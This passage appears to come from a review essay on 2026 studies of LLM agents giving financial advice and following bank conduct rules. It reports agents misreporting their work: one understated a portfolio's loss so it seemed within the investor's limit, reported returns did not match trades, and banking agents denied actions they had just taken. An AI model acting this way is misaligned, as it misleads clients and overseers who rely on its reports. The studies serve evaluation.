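The gap has nearly disappeared in programming for three of these models, but it remains large elsewhere. Across all eight models and all tasks, success fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. The test itself may account for part of this drop. Chen and colleagues scored only the final response, which is stricter than stopping at the first correct answer. Five of the eight models, ranging from a small open model to Claude Sonnet 5, each solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks. Such different models would be unlikely to have such similar results unless something in the test was also limiting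 their scores.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports much smaller drops on some tasks. When the user added some of the facts in two later messages, GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 96% in maths, from 80% to 76% in database queries and from 86% to 80% in programming. In tasks that required searching for information, however, it fell from 65% to 46%. Two late additions are probably easier to handle than a problem that arrives entirely in fragments.

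Real clients also change their minds. GPT-5.5's maths score fell to 80.5% when the user added facts, revised earlier ones and switched between related tasks, doing each twice. Switching tasks lowered scores the most. Three models scored zero on the programming tasks under these conditions, but Tack and colleagues report that several agents had reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so these zeros largely reflect that limit.

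Even a change that the user withdraws can cause errors. In one of Chen and colleagues' problems, a chef buys four bags of onions. The user suggests two bags instead, then tells the model to ignore the suggestion. Across all tasks, these withdrawn suggestions lowered success by a further 8.1 points, and about 60% of the new errors contained the withdrawn detail. A client who asks about a riskier fund and decides against it could still receive advice that takes that fund into account.

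Training can reduce these losses. The method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) closed 75–100% of the gap on maths tasks. Until developers fix the problem more widely, a score from complete instructions is an unreliable guide to which system to choose. Among the voice systems in *SCB* (2026), the one that scored highest on complete instructions fell from 85.0% to 55.0% when the details came in stages, while GPT-4o Realtime rose from 70.0% to 76.6%.

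### A hidden investment strategy

In all these tests, the user eventually supplies every fact, whether or not the model asks. *FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the agent has to ask. A language model plays an investor who has a precise, six-component strategy for trading US stocks but opens with a vague request. The agent has to find out what the strategy is, test it on past market data and deliver a report.

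| Component | Examples of what the investor may want |
|---|---|
| Stock selection | Cheap stocks, recent winners or recent losers |
| Market timing | Always invested, or in and out according to price trends |
| Portfolio construction | Equal amounts in each stock, or more in larger companies |
| Risk control | No rule, or a move to cash after losses reach a set level |
| Execution | One purchase, or several spread over time |
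| Transaction cost | None, or a fixed rate |

A generator combines these options at random and leaves out combinations that make no sense. It can produce about 3.8 million strategies, not counting variations in numbers such as the size of a loss limit. Cao and colleagues tested agents on the first ten.

The investor discusses only what the agent asks about or proposes. If the agent asks at what loss it should sell, the investor gives the exact figure. If the agent proposes a rule that conflicts with the strategy, the investor objects and explains what it wants. If the agent delivers a file that departs from the strategy, the investor names the part that is wrong, such as position sizes, but doesn't explain the strategy again.

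The agent also receives no market data. It must get the data from the web or from a service with 247 financial data tools, then run a backtest, which calculates how the strategy would have performed in the past. The investor tells the agent the latest date from which it may use data. If the agent ignores that date, the strategy can look much better than it is, because the backtest can use information that no investor had at the time.

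The scoring covers 45 aspects of the work. Fifteen are vetoes, and a session succeeds only if it passes all of them and the investor is satisfied. For some of the vetoes, programs check that the data respect the cutoff date, that trades follow the signals that trigger them, and that the reported returns match the delivered trades. Other vetoes compare each component of the delivered strategy with the hidden strategy.

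The strategy vetoes are lenient towards agents that don't ask. A session fails if the agent ignores a requirement the investor stated, but an agent that never raised the requirement loses marks and can still pass. An adviser who has to recommend suitable investments couldn't defend an unsuitable one by saying they never asked, because finding out the client's needs is part of the job.

### What the agents asked and delivered

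Cao and colleagues tested four agents, each running on a model from its own developer: Claude Code (Claude Opus 5.5), Codex (GPT-6.1 Sol), Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3). They also tested Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. A session could last at most six rounds, and the agent had 300 seconds in each. Each system attempted every task three times, and none of the 150 sessions succeeded.

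They measured elicitation with a simple ratio:

coverage = details the investor stated after the opening request / details missing from the opening request.

If a strategy has seven details, the opening request includes three, and the agent's questions bring out two of the other four, coverage is 50%. The "passed the judge" column below counts sessions in which the investor was satisfied and the work passed the four vetoes that a language model decides alone.

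| System | Coverage | Investor satisfied (of 30) | Also passed the judge (of 30) | Passed everything | Rounds cut off at 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 9 | 7 | 0 | 65% |
| Codex | 64% | 10 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Gemini CLI | 57% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Kimi Code | 57% | 6 | 2 | 0 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without tools | 41% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The strategies contained 6.7 details on average, of which 1.3 to 2.2 never came up. The delivered strategies got 66–83% of these wrong or left them out, so a typical session ended with one or two errors that the agent could have avoided by asking.

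Even an agent that asked the investor every necessary question would have needed to do much better at the later steps. In 25 of the 120 sessions with the four agents, the agent delivered the investor's strategy. In 15 of those 25, it also kept to the cutoff date, and in 14 of those 15, it placed every trade after its signal. The delivered trades did not reproduce the reported returns in any of those 14 sessions.

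The simulated investor was also unusually easy to question, because it answered every specific question directly. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in simulated legal consultations based on 461 Chinese and American court cases, with clients who cooperated, deferred to the lawyer, volunteered little, or were hostile. The models did worst with the clients who deferred or held back, although these clients most needed a lawyer to guide them.

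DLawBench also shows that counting the facts an agent gathers isn't enough to measure how well it asks questions. GLM-5.1 included 77% of the relevant facts in its final memo but asked only 36% of the questions that legal experts considered necessary. Clients must have supplied many of those facts without being asked for them directly, so the model would probably do worse with someone who says little. The best model, GPT-5.5, asked 58% of the necessary questions. The benchmark limited consultations to ten turns, which may have lowered these figures.

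### Satisfied investors with wrong results

The simulated investor in FinCosmos was satisfied in 35 of the 150 sessions, but a program found a disqualifying fault in all 35. In 29 of them, the agent left out the list of trades or the prices, so nobody could recalculate the returns. In 15, it used data from after the cutoff or recorded a trade before its signal, and in 15 it delivered the wrong strategy. Some sessions had more than one of these faults, and two had only other faults.

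In one session with Kimi Code, the investor wanted a short-term reversal strategy, which buys stocks that have recently fallen in the hope that they will recover. The agent instead ranked stocks by momentum over the previous 21 days, which favours stocks that have recently risen.

The investor had also asked for a stop if the portfolio fell 20% from its peak. The agent reported a largest fall of 18.96% and said it had calculated this from the record of the portfolio's value that it had delivered. A program calculated 21.91% from the same record. The report therefore implied that the strategy had stayed within the investor's limit when it had broken it. The agent did respect the cutoff date, and the investor was satisfied.

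The simulated investor had the whole strategy in its instructions but accepted the opposite one. It could have detected the mismatch from the word "momentum". The false loss figure was harder to detect because the simulator read only 12,000 characters of the delivered files and did no calculations on them. Real clients may be no more careful, since the people who played customers in τ-bench judged most of the failed episodes successful.

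A language model judge caught more of the faults, but 17 of the 35 sessions would still have passed if its four vetoes had been the only ones. In 10 of the 17, the strategy, the data and the timing of the trades passed their checks, and the faults were in the returns or in the completeness of the files. The other seven must have failed a check on the strategy, the cutoff date or the timing of trades, because no other vetoes remained. The judge couldn't catch most of these faults from the conversation and the report alone.

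The choice of scorer also changes which agent looks best. Gemini CLI tied with Codex for first place on investor satisfaction, but the judge rejected all ten of the Gemini CLI sessions that had satisfied the investor and only two of Codex's. Sessions that satisfied the investor averaged 50.8 out of 100 before the vetoes, compared with 21.0 for the agents' other sessions. Satisfaction is therefore some evidence of quality, but not proof that a result is correct.

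### Which results depend on the limits and strict checks

The finding that no session succeeded depends partly on how strict the checks are. At least 119 of the 120 agent sessions failed each of two veto checks, an audit of the results and a check that the backtest files are complete. Without those two checks, two Codex sessions would have passed, although their reported returns still didn't match their trades. If the requirement for a list of trades and prices were dropped as well, 10 sessions, or 8%, would have passed. An 8% success rate is still poor, but a firm could fix a missing file far more easily than a wrong strategy.

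The time limit is a bigger concern. The harness cut off 70% of the agents' rounds at 300 seconds, so longer rounds might have helped a lot. More rounds would probably have helped little, because only eight of the 120 sessions reached the six-round limit, and in 77 the investor gave up and left.

Two financial experts reviewed 60 of the failed sessions and attributed 53 failures to the agent, 3 to the simulated investor and 4 to the scoring. Eight of the 60 came from the model without tools, which had no way to get data. Without those eight, the agents would still be responsible for at least 45 of the remaining 52.

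However, the experts could blame only the agent, the investor or the scoring, not the time limit. They judged that the investor had left too early in at most 3 of the 41 sampled sessions in which it walked away, and Cao and colleagues conclude that the agents had mostly stalled. But an agent that the harness interrupts every five minutes may look stalled even when it is making progress. The experts' verdict is good evidence that the simulated investor behaved sensibly, but it shows little about what the agents could do with more time.

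Cao and colleagues also gave Claude Code a memory that persisted between sessions and let it practise each task with feedback on its scores. It eventually passed all ten tasks, each after 12 to 132 sessions. The limits are part of each task, so the agent presumably passed under the same 300 seconds. If so, the tasks can be done within the limits, at least by an agent that can reuse what it worked out earlier.

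These successes are less impressive than they sound. The agent passed 10 of 506 sessions, about 2%. An agent with a constant 2% chance of passing has a better than even chance of failing 30 sessions in a row, so Claude Code's original 0 out of 30 is compatible with the same low success rate. The decline in failed vetoes is better evidence of learning. On the median task, they fell from 6.3 per session in the first five sessions to 2.6 in the last five before the agent passed. But a real client won't come back dozens of times with the same request, and Cao and colleagues warn that the feedback could have leaked information about the hidden strategy from one attempt to the next.

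Ten tasks are too few for a confident claim about all 3.8 million strategies. If the agents could reliably handle a quarter of the strategies, a random sample of ten would still include none from that quarter about 6% of the time. All the strategies also involve buying US stocks, so the results provide little evidence about how the agents would handle pensions, insurance or mortgages.

The elicitation results depend less on the time limit. Asking a question takes a few seconds, and an agent could have asked several in the first round before starting work. The model without tools never ran out of time and still raised only 41% of the missing details. But 62 of the 120 agent sessions ended before a fourth round, often because the investor had left. With longer rounds, more investors might have stayed and the agents might have asked more, so their coverage could be somewhat higher than 54–64%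 in a service without these limits.

The gap between satisfaction and correctness is the result that depends least on the limits. In the 35 satisfied sessions, the investor ended the conversation by accepting the work. With more time, the agents might have included the missing trades or corrected the strategy, but this wouldn't have helped the investor or the judge notice the remaining faults, because neither recalculated anything. A firm that relies on customer ratings or a language model's reading of transcripts would have the same problem, whatever limits it sets.

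The main experiment can't show how much of the failure came from having to ask, because every agent started with the vague request. A firm could measure this by giving agents the complete strategy at the start of half the sessions, using the type of comparison in Laban and colleagues' study. If it also ran both versions with 300-second and 20-minute rounds, it could distinguish the effects of poor questioning, poor analysis and lack of time.

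Even that test would use an investor who knows their strategy to the exact percentage. Most people looking for financial advice have no such strategy. They may know that they want to buy a house and that they dislike losing money, but not how large a loss would make them sell. If asked for the figure, they will guess or give no answer.

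## Investment advice from complete client profiles and from people's own questions

People may have to answer a question about risk before they get investment advice, though some can't say how large a loss would make them sell. Their answer can determine most of the recommendation, even when the adviser also knows their age, income and savings. Researchers have studied this by giving models complete client profiles and, separately, by collecting the questions people write themselves.

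### Willingness to take risk and capacity to bear loss

A client's willingness to take risk is how she feels about risking losses for possible gains. Her capacity for risk is how much she could lose and still meet her goals, which depends on her savings, income and debts, and on when she needs the money. A recommendation is suitable only if it fits both.

Suppose a client has $50,000 and needs $40,000 of it in two years for a deposit on a house. When the adviser asks about risk, she picks the most aggressive answer. An adviser who went by that answer alone might recommend putting 85% of her money in stocks. But she can afford to lose only $10,000, or 20% of her savings. If the adviser wants her to be able to withstand a 40% fall in stocks, and the rest of her money keeps its value, then

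largest affordable share in stocks = largest affordable loss / assumed fall in stocks = 20% / 40% = 50%.

With 85% in stocks, the same fall would cost her $17,000 and leave her $7,000 short of the deposit. Her capacity therefore limits her to 50%, however willing she is to take risk. For a wealthy client who hates losing money, willingness sets the limit instead. A simple rule for both clients is to recommend no more than the lower of the two limits.

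### Which facts determine the recommendation

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether four OpenAI models took the whole client into account. They created 1,000 client profiles that varied in ten characteristics, including age, income, savings, debt, investment timeline and stated risk tolerance. Older people tend to have more savings, which makes it hard to tell whether age or savings affected a recommendation. Ross and Lo avoided this problem with Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the full range of each characteristic while keeping the characteristics nearly unrelated. In their profiles, the correlation between age and savings was 0.025.

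Each model received a complete profile and divided the client's money among 20 investment products. Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict the share allocated to each type of investment from the profile. They measured how much each characteristic contributed to the surrogate's predictions and scaled the contributions to add up to 100%. These percentages are informative only if the surrogate predicts well. For GPT-4o's stock allocations, the surrogate explained 88% of the variation between clients.

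They summarised the result with a concentration score:

concentration = sum over characteristics of (share of contribution)².

The score is 1 if one characteristic determines everything and 1/k if k characteristics matter equally. For GPT-4o's stock allocations, the score was 0.78, nearly all of which came from stated risk tolerance. The table shows how much risk tolerance contributed without web search and then with it.

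| Model | Stocks | Bonds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% → 81% | 74% → 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% → 62% | 58% → 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% → 63% | 39% → 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% → 51% | 52% → 43% |

The models did use other facts for some investments. Whether the client was saving for education mattered most for tax-advantaged accounts, which makes sense because these included a college savings plan. GPT-5.4 based its cash allocations mainly on how much readily available money the client had. But risk tolerance had the most influence on stock and bond allocations, where the client's capacity for risk matters most.

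In the web search condition, the models had to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions before answering. The largest improvement was in GPT-4o's cash allocations, where the contribution of risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42%. The effect on stocks was small, and for GPT-5.4 Mini it went in the wrong direction. Ross and Lo report that concentration rose by 16% for GPT-4o's stocks, but this must be an error if the shares in the table are right. The largest share fell from 88% to 81%, and with a largest share of 81%, concentration can't be higher than 0.69.

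Searching also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43 for GPT-5.4. This is unsurprising, because current interest rates are the same for everyone and can't be used to judge a client's capacity for loss.

### Whether relying on the stated answer is a fault

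Other researchers consider the same pattern broadly appropriate. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles. Ross and Lo report that Fieberg and colleagues also found that stated risk tolerance drove the recommendations, and considered this consistent with modern portfolio theory. In the simplest version of that theory, all investors hold the same mix of risky assets and differ only in how much money they put into it. Their risk aversion determines that amount, so an adviser should respond strongly to a client's risk tolerance.

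This defence works for clients with plenty of capacity but not for the client with the house deposit, because the simple theory leaves out bills due on a particular date. The disagreement is partly about which clients a test should include.

A large contribution from risk tolerance doesn't prove that the recommendations were unsuitable, either. An adviser who always followed the lower of a client's willingness and capacity to take risk would also appear to rely on willingness if capacity was rarely the lower one in the sample. But about a quarter of Ross and Lo's clients had an investment timeline of one to five years, which should often have reduced their recommended allocation to stocks. For GPT-4o, all characteristics other than risk tolerance together contributed only 12%. A more direct test would compare the recommendations for willing clients with short and long timelines.

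It is unclear whether human advisers are a good standard for how strongly a model should respond to a client's profile. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) cites one study in which a language model reacted to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers did, and another in which human advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. These findings don't show whether models react too much or human advisers react too little.

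### The same person asked twice

Fieberg and colleagues' defence also assumes that the client's answer is accurate. Bakshi and colleagues checked this using a survey that asked American households the same question in 2007 and 2009, with four possible answers ranging from no financial risk to substantial risk. Among the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time. The 2008 financial crisis may have changed some people's minds, but in a separate study with no crisis between interviews, 36% of 171 people changed their answer by at least two points on a 0–10 scale within six months.

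The researchers then gave seven models the profiles of 800 of these households and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. Each model received every profile twice, with the same 2007 facts but an answer to the risk question from a different year each time. The table shows the average change in the recommendation, in percentage points.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Identical prompt repeated |
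|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

For a household with $37,000 in financial assets, a changed answer would move roughly $9,000 to $13,000 into or out of stocks. Chance variation in the models' replies explains little of this (last column). A benchmark that uses one fixed answer per client would not detect the problem, and might give a higher score to a model that reacts strongly to the answer.

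The advice was least stable for younger people. Averaged over the seven models, it moved by 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and those changes also shifted the models' advice more.

In a further experiment that bears on capacity, Bakshi and colleagues described 100 other households eleven times each, once for every answer on the 0–10 scale. At the highest answer, the models recommended 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over, so they did limit risk for older clients. But the recommended share of stocks rose about as steeply with the answer for the poorest third of households as for the richest. The models apparently treated age, but not a lack of wealth, as a reason for caution. These models are newer than the ones Ross and Lo tested and come from five developers,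 so older OpenAI models aren't the only ones that neglect capacity.

### How far the advice should move

Some movement is right, since a client's answer carries real information about her attitude. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much is justified using a standard method for noisy measurements. The best estimate of the client's attitude is

estimate = prediction from other facts + λ × (answer − prediction),

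where λ is the weight that the answer deserves beyond what the other facts predict. It is calculated as

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²).

Here ρ, the correlation between the two years' answers, is 0.47, and R², the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and income predict, is 0.21. This makes λ about 0.33. The four answers can be numbered from 1 for no risk to 4 for substantial risk. If the other facts about a client predict a 2 and she answers 4, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.66.

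By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. These estimates are less certain than the measured movement because they treat every change of answer as noise and assume that each model showed its full response to a client's attitude when the prompt described the answers as very reliable. If ρ were 0.8, higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, six models would still react 1.3 to 1.5 times too strongly, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the standard.

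Warning models that people often change their answers made the advice steadier for most of them, but it also moved recommendations towards the middle. With the warning, the models advised clients who had refused all financial risk to hold an average of 22% in stocks instead of 4%, which is worse advice for any client who meant what she said.

Bakshi and colleagues also tested a clarifying question on 200 households. The models saw the client's previous answer and a new one that was one level away. In one version, the client said the new answer was a mistake, and in another, she said she had changed her mind. The researchers wanted the advice to change when she had changed her mind but not when she had made a mistake.

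| What the model received | Unwanted movement after a mistaken answer | Response to a real change, compared with advising at once |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers only | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Both answers and a warning about noise | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Both answers, a clarifying question and the reply | 1.9 points | 112% |

The question worked because the reply distinguished the two cases, which a general warning can't do. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so most of the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation. But this was a best case, because the harness supplied the question and the scripted client knew whether she had made a mistake and said so clearly. Real clients may not know, and agents may fail to ask, as they often did in FinCosmos.

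Tests with complete profiles can't measure whether a model asks for the information it needs, since nothing is missing. They can show faults that better questioning wouldn't fix. GPT-4o, for example, gave little weight to the timeline even though every profile stated it. A good result would prove less, because a model that handles complete profiles well might still do badly with what people actually write.

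### What people write when they ask for advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write to a language model for financial advice and kept 952 responses. Respondents first described their situation, including whatever they thought would help, then asked one question about spending and one about investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words and the questions 27 words each. About 65% of the descriptions contained a specific number, but only 34% gave a dollar amount. When asking about investing, 40% of respondents mentioned their attitude to risk. Only 6% mentioned liquidity (how easily they could get at their money) in any of the three messages.

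One 25-year-old gave their income, monthly rent and total savings, then asked where to put money now that interest rates were falling. They didn't say when they would need the money or how large a loss they would accept. Ross and Lo's profiles always included a timeline and a risk tolerance, so an adviser working from them would know much more than one answering this person's question.

The researchers changed the figures in this message to fit a simulated 26-year-old and sent it to GPT-5.2. The model suggested broad stock funds for money the client wouldn't need for at least five years, and savings accounts or government bonds for money needed sooner. The message didn't say when the client would need the money, and the model covered both cases instead of asking, which left the client to work out which one applied. Across all the responses, 84% discussed liquidity, often by recommending an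 emergency fund. Such general advice can make up for some of what people leave out.

These messages may still be more informative than ordinary ones, because respondents were told to include helpful details and assume the model knew nothing about them. But a real user could add facts in later messages, while these respondents got no reply.

### The effect of following the advice for a lifetime

Choukhmane and colleagues used the messages to estimate what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year. They simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death, at 90 at the latest. Each year, the software picked a message written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, replaced its figures with the simulated person's own, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The software then drew that year's investment returns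 and changes in pay or employment at random, and the results became the starting point for the next year.

Following the advice would improve on what many people do now. Virtually everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas over 20% of survey respondents in every age group had less. Almost all the simulated people owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and they reduced the share they held in stocks after about age 45. This result is compatible with Ross and Lo's criticism, because advice can be better than what most people do without it and still be unsuitable for someone with unusual needs.

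The advice was worse at responding to events. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half and the recommended spending fell by a similar percentage, even if they had enough savings to make up for some of the lost income. In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a common rule of thumb, although the researchers' economic model implied that people should usually withdraw more.

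Incomplete messages explain only part of this. When Choukhmane and colleagues added the simulated person's full financial details to the original message, the response to job loss was nearly the same. Their own structured prompt worked better, with spending falling less after a job loss and recovering faster. That prompt included all the details, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and told the model to act as a professional trained in lifetime financial planning. The wording and framing of the request mattered more here than the missing figures. Neither change made the model more likely to rebalance a portfolio whose mix had drifted as prices moved.

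### How much depends on the person asking

The researchers repeated the simulation using only messages from particular groups. Average wealth at age 60 was 4.1% lower with messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong, and 5.7% lower with messages from people who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice. It was 4.1% lower with messages from women than from men. Income, employment and market returns followed the same paths in every simulation, so these gaps came from the messages and the model's replies to them.

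Choukhmane and colleagues separated the effect of what men and women wrote from the effect of the model's response to gender. They randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender. They measured the first effect by comparing men's and women's messages with the same label, and the second by comparing the same messages with different labels.

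Messages written by women led to a recommended share of diversified stocks that was 0.96 points lower in a given year. Labeling the writer as female lowered it by a further 0.54 points. What people wrote accounted for 0.96 / 1.50, or 64%, of the combined difference, though given the standard errors, the true share is plausibly between about 50% and 78%. This estimate applies only to the gender gap in diversified stocks, not to all variation in financial advice. For individual stocks, cryptocurrency and similar holdings, the whole gap came from the messages. Labels stating the writer's race had no clear effect.

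In any single reply, chance affected the recommended share of stocks more than gender did. When the researchers sent the same message through the whole process five times, the recommended share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. A small but consistent gender gap still adds up over many clients and years, whereas random variation averages out. Bakshi and colleagues found much less variation between repeated prompts, perhaps because they asked for a single number instead of written advice that a second model interpreted.

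A firm that tested its agent only on profiles written by financial experts would miss these differences between customers who know what to ask and those who don't.

### Judging the advice and acting on it

The simulated people did whatever the model recommended, but real clients may ignore the advice, follow only part of it or misread it, as many participants in the medical trial did. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore describe their results as the effect of following advice, not of receiving it. They cite early evidence that users of one AI investment service acted on its recommendations, although those who intervened more tended to get worse returns for the risk they took.

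Clients may judge the quality of a recommendation by the way it is written. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 American adults advice on eight financial decisions, such as paying off credit card debt or holding too much of one stock. They wrote each recommendation in the style of an AI assistant, a professional financial planner and an online community. The recommendation, the figures and the main reasons stayed the same. Some participants saw a label naming the matching source, some saw a wrong label and some saw none.

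Participants rated the planner's style as clearer, better reasoned and more relevant than the AI style, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also thought it was less likely to mislead or cause financial harm. When they saw all three versions of a new case side by side, 47% ranked the planner's style first, 29% the online community's and 24% the AI assistant's. The preference for the planner's style was just as strong without labels, so participants were responding to the writing, not just to a claim of expertise.

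The versions weren't perfectly matched. Independent readers found extra information that might matter in five of the eight sets, mostly in the online community's version. This is less of a problem for the main comparison, between the planner's style and the AI style. Participants also had no money at stake and reported only whether they would feel comfortable following the advice.

The experiment shows that a firm could raise its agent's ratings by rewriting the advice in a more professional style, without making it more suitable. Every version made the same recommendation, so the experiment didn't test whether people without financial training can tell good advice from bad.

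A firm could test readers' judgment by varying the recommendation as well as the writing style. It could describe the client who needs her house deposit in two years, then show readers a recommendation to put either 30% or 85% in stocks, each written in a plain and a professional style. If readers were as comfortable with 85% as with 30%, or preferred the professional version of the 85% recommendation to the plain version of the 30% one, their approval would not protect against unsuitable advice.

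## Bank rules tested with different agent software and repeated trials

A bank's agent has to give suitable advice and also follow conduct rules, such as when to refund a payment and what to keep from a customer under investigation. The harness, the software around the model, determines how the rules reach the model and whether anything checks the agent's actions. A bank can change the harness and keep the same model, so it needs to know whether test results for one harness apply to another.

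### One bank, five harnesses

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models in a simulated retail bank with a 40-section operations manual. The manual's 11 families of rules paraphrase European law on consumer credit, payments, investor protection, data protection and money laundering. Some are stricter than the law, so a violation of the manual is not necessarily illegal. The tools that change the bank's records always work, so the bank itself does not block forbidden actions.

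| Harness | How it works |
|---|---|
| Pipeline | The bank's software runs the relevant checks first, and the model returns a list of actions and a message to the customer |
| Tool loop | The model has the whole manual and calls one tool at a time, for up to 20 steps |
| Policy by search | As the tool loop, but the model has to search for sections of the manual |
| Long memory | As the tool loop, plus 80 harmless entries of customer history |
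| Reviewer | As the tool loop, but the same model, in a second role, approves or blocks every message and every change to the records |

The 156 cases consist of 39 situations, each written in two wordings and tested with and without pressure from an impatient customer. A program scored the agent's actions and messages, recording a violation if the agent did or said something forbidden and an over-refusal if it failed to do something required. A case was correct if it had neither. Huyut gives correct rates for each model but violation rates only for all four models together. The pipeline's violation rate below is derived from the overall total of 287.

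| | Pipeline | Tool loop | Policy by search | Long memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash, correct | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash, correct | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next, correct | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| gemma-4-31b, correct | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| All models, correct | 90.5% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 92.1% |
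| All models, violations | 7.4% | 9.6% | 11.5% | 11.1% | 6.4% |

Averaged over the models, the choice of harness made a difference of only 4.8 points. But qwen3.8-flash-next got 18 more cases right with the reviewer than when it had to search for the policy, and went from last place to first. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the harness made no detectable difference.

The evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others is weaker than it looks in the table. A clear effect in one model and none in another doesn't prove that the two models differ, because chance affects both results. The appropriate check is an interaction test, which estimates how often differences this large between models would arise if the harness affected them all equally. The estimate was 7% of the time (p = 0.07), just above the usual 5% threshold, so Huyut calls the result suggestive. The tests within each model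 may also make the effects look more certain than they are, because they treat four versions of one situation as four separate cases.

The reviewer's benefit is better established. The reviewer removed a third of the violations without increasing over-refusals, although it used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. Huyut had predicted more over-refusals, and another study had found that this kind of reviewer rejected many correct answers in mathematics.

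### Rules that failed in every harness

Two rules about dates account for almost three quarters of the violations. Customers may withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the bank refunds unauthorised payments only if they are less than 13 months old. The simulated date was 26 October 2026, so a customer who had signed on 11 October was one day late. Agents often processed such withdrawals. The reviewer raised the share of unauthorised payment cases handled correctly from 69% to 88% but did not improve the results for withdrawals, probably because it miscounted the days as the agent did. Huyut recommends using ordinary code for rules like these.

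Huyut's first, easier version of the test did not reveal this problem. In that version, customers sent one message and gave the number of days instead of a date, and the manual had only 11 sections. The agents got at least 97% of cases right in every harness. Huyut then made the test harder in several ways at once, so the dates may not explain the whole drop.

The four models are moderately sized, and Huyut turned their reasoning off. A stronger model might count the days correctly, which would remove most of the violations and could change how much the harness matters.

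### What the agents did and what they told the customer

Huyut also had two language models compare the agents' messages with their actions. In 75 of the 287 episodes with a violation, or 26%, both models found that the agent had denied doing something it had just done. Typically, the agent processed a late withdrawal, the customer asked for an exception, and the agent replied that the period had expired and it couldn't process the withdrawal. The customer would have believed that the loan was still in place. Agents very rarely claimed to have done something they had not.

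Denials were most common in the pipeline, which has the model write its list of actions before its message. They accompanied 19 of the 46 violations there. In several episodes the model noticed its mistake about the date halfway through the message, when it had already listed the withdrawal. Asking for the message first might prevent some of these errors, but Huyut did not test this.

The 26% is approximate because it depends on the judges and on the customer's scripted reply. Huyut checked 100 episodes without seeing the judges' labels and mostly agreed with them about denials, but no second person checked the episodes. Even if the true share is lower, anyone who reviewed only the conversations would record some violations as correct refusals. The judge in Im's study similarly passed forbidden changes when the conversation went smoothly.

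### A customer who follows a script

In Huyut's test, the customer's second message doesn't depend on the agent's first reply. If the agent should refuse the request, the customer pushes back: "It's only just over the period, surely you can make an exception?" If the request is allowed, the customer asks whether everything is done.

The customer's messages are scripted, so every model in every harness receives the same words. Huyut could therefore compare the agent with a reviewer to the plain tool loop case by case. In 24 cases, only the plain tool loop broke a rule, and in 4, only the agent with a reviewer did. The other 596 pairs had the same outcome. With a simulated customer, some of the 28 differences could have come from what the customer said. A script also avoids the errors that simulators make.

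The disadvantage of scripted customer messages is that the agent's replies can't change them. An agent that asks a question gets the next scripted line instead of an answer, and one that has just processed a withdrawal still gets a plea for an exception. The plea only makes sense after a refusal, so it may have encouraged some of the denials. The test also can't show whether a clear explanation would have satisfied the customer, or whether an agent that refused twice would have given in the fifth time.

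In the banking version of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark used in the studies with real people, the simulated customer is partly scripted. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives the customer conditional instructions, and a language model improvises the rest. In one task, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. Human annotators found errors that could prevent success in only 4 of 194 conversations.

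### Finding the rules and being handed them

This benchmark has 97 tasks, such as replacing cards, disputing payments and opening accounts. The rules are spread over 698 documents, and a task requires about 19 on average. The agent starts without many of the tools it needs and can use them only after finding their names in the documents.

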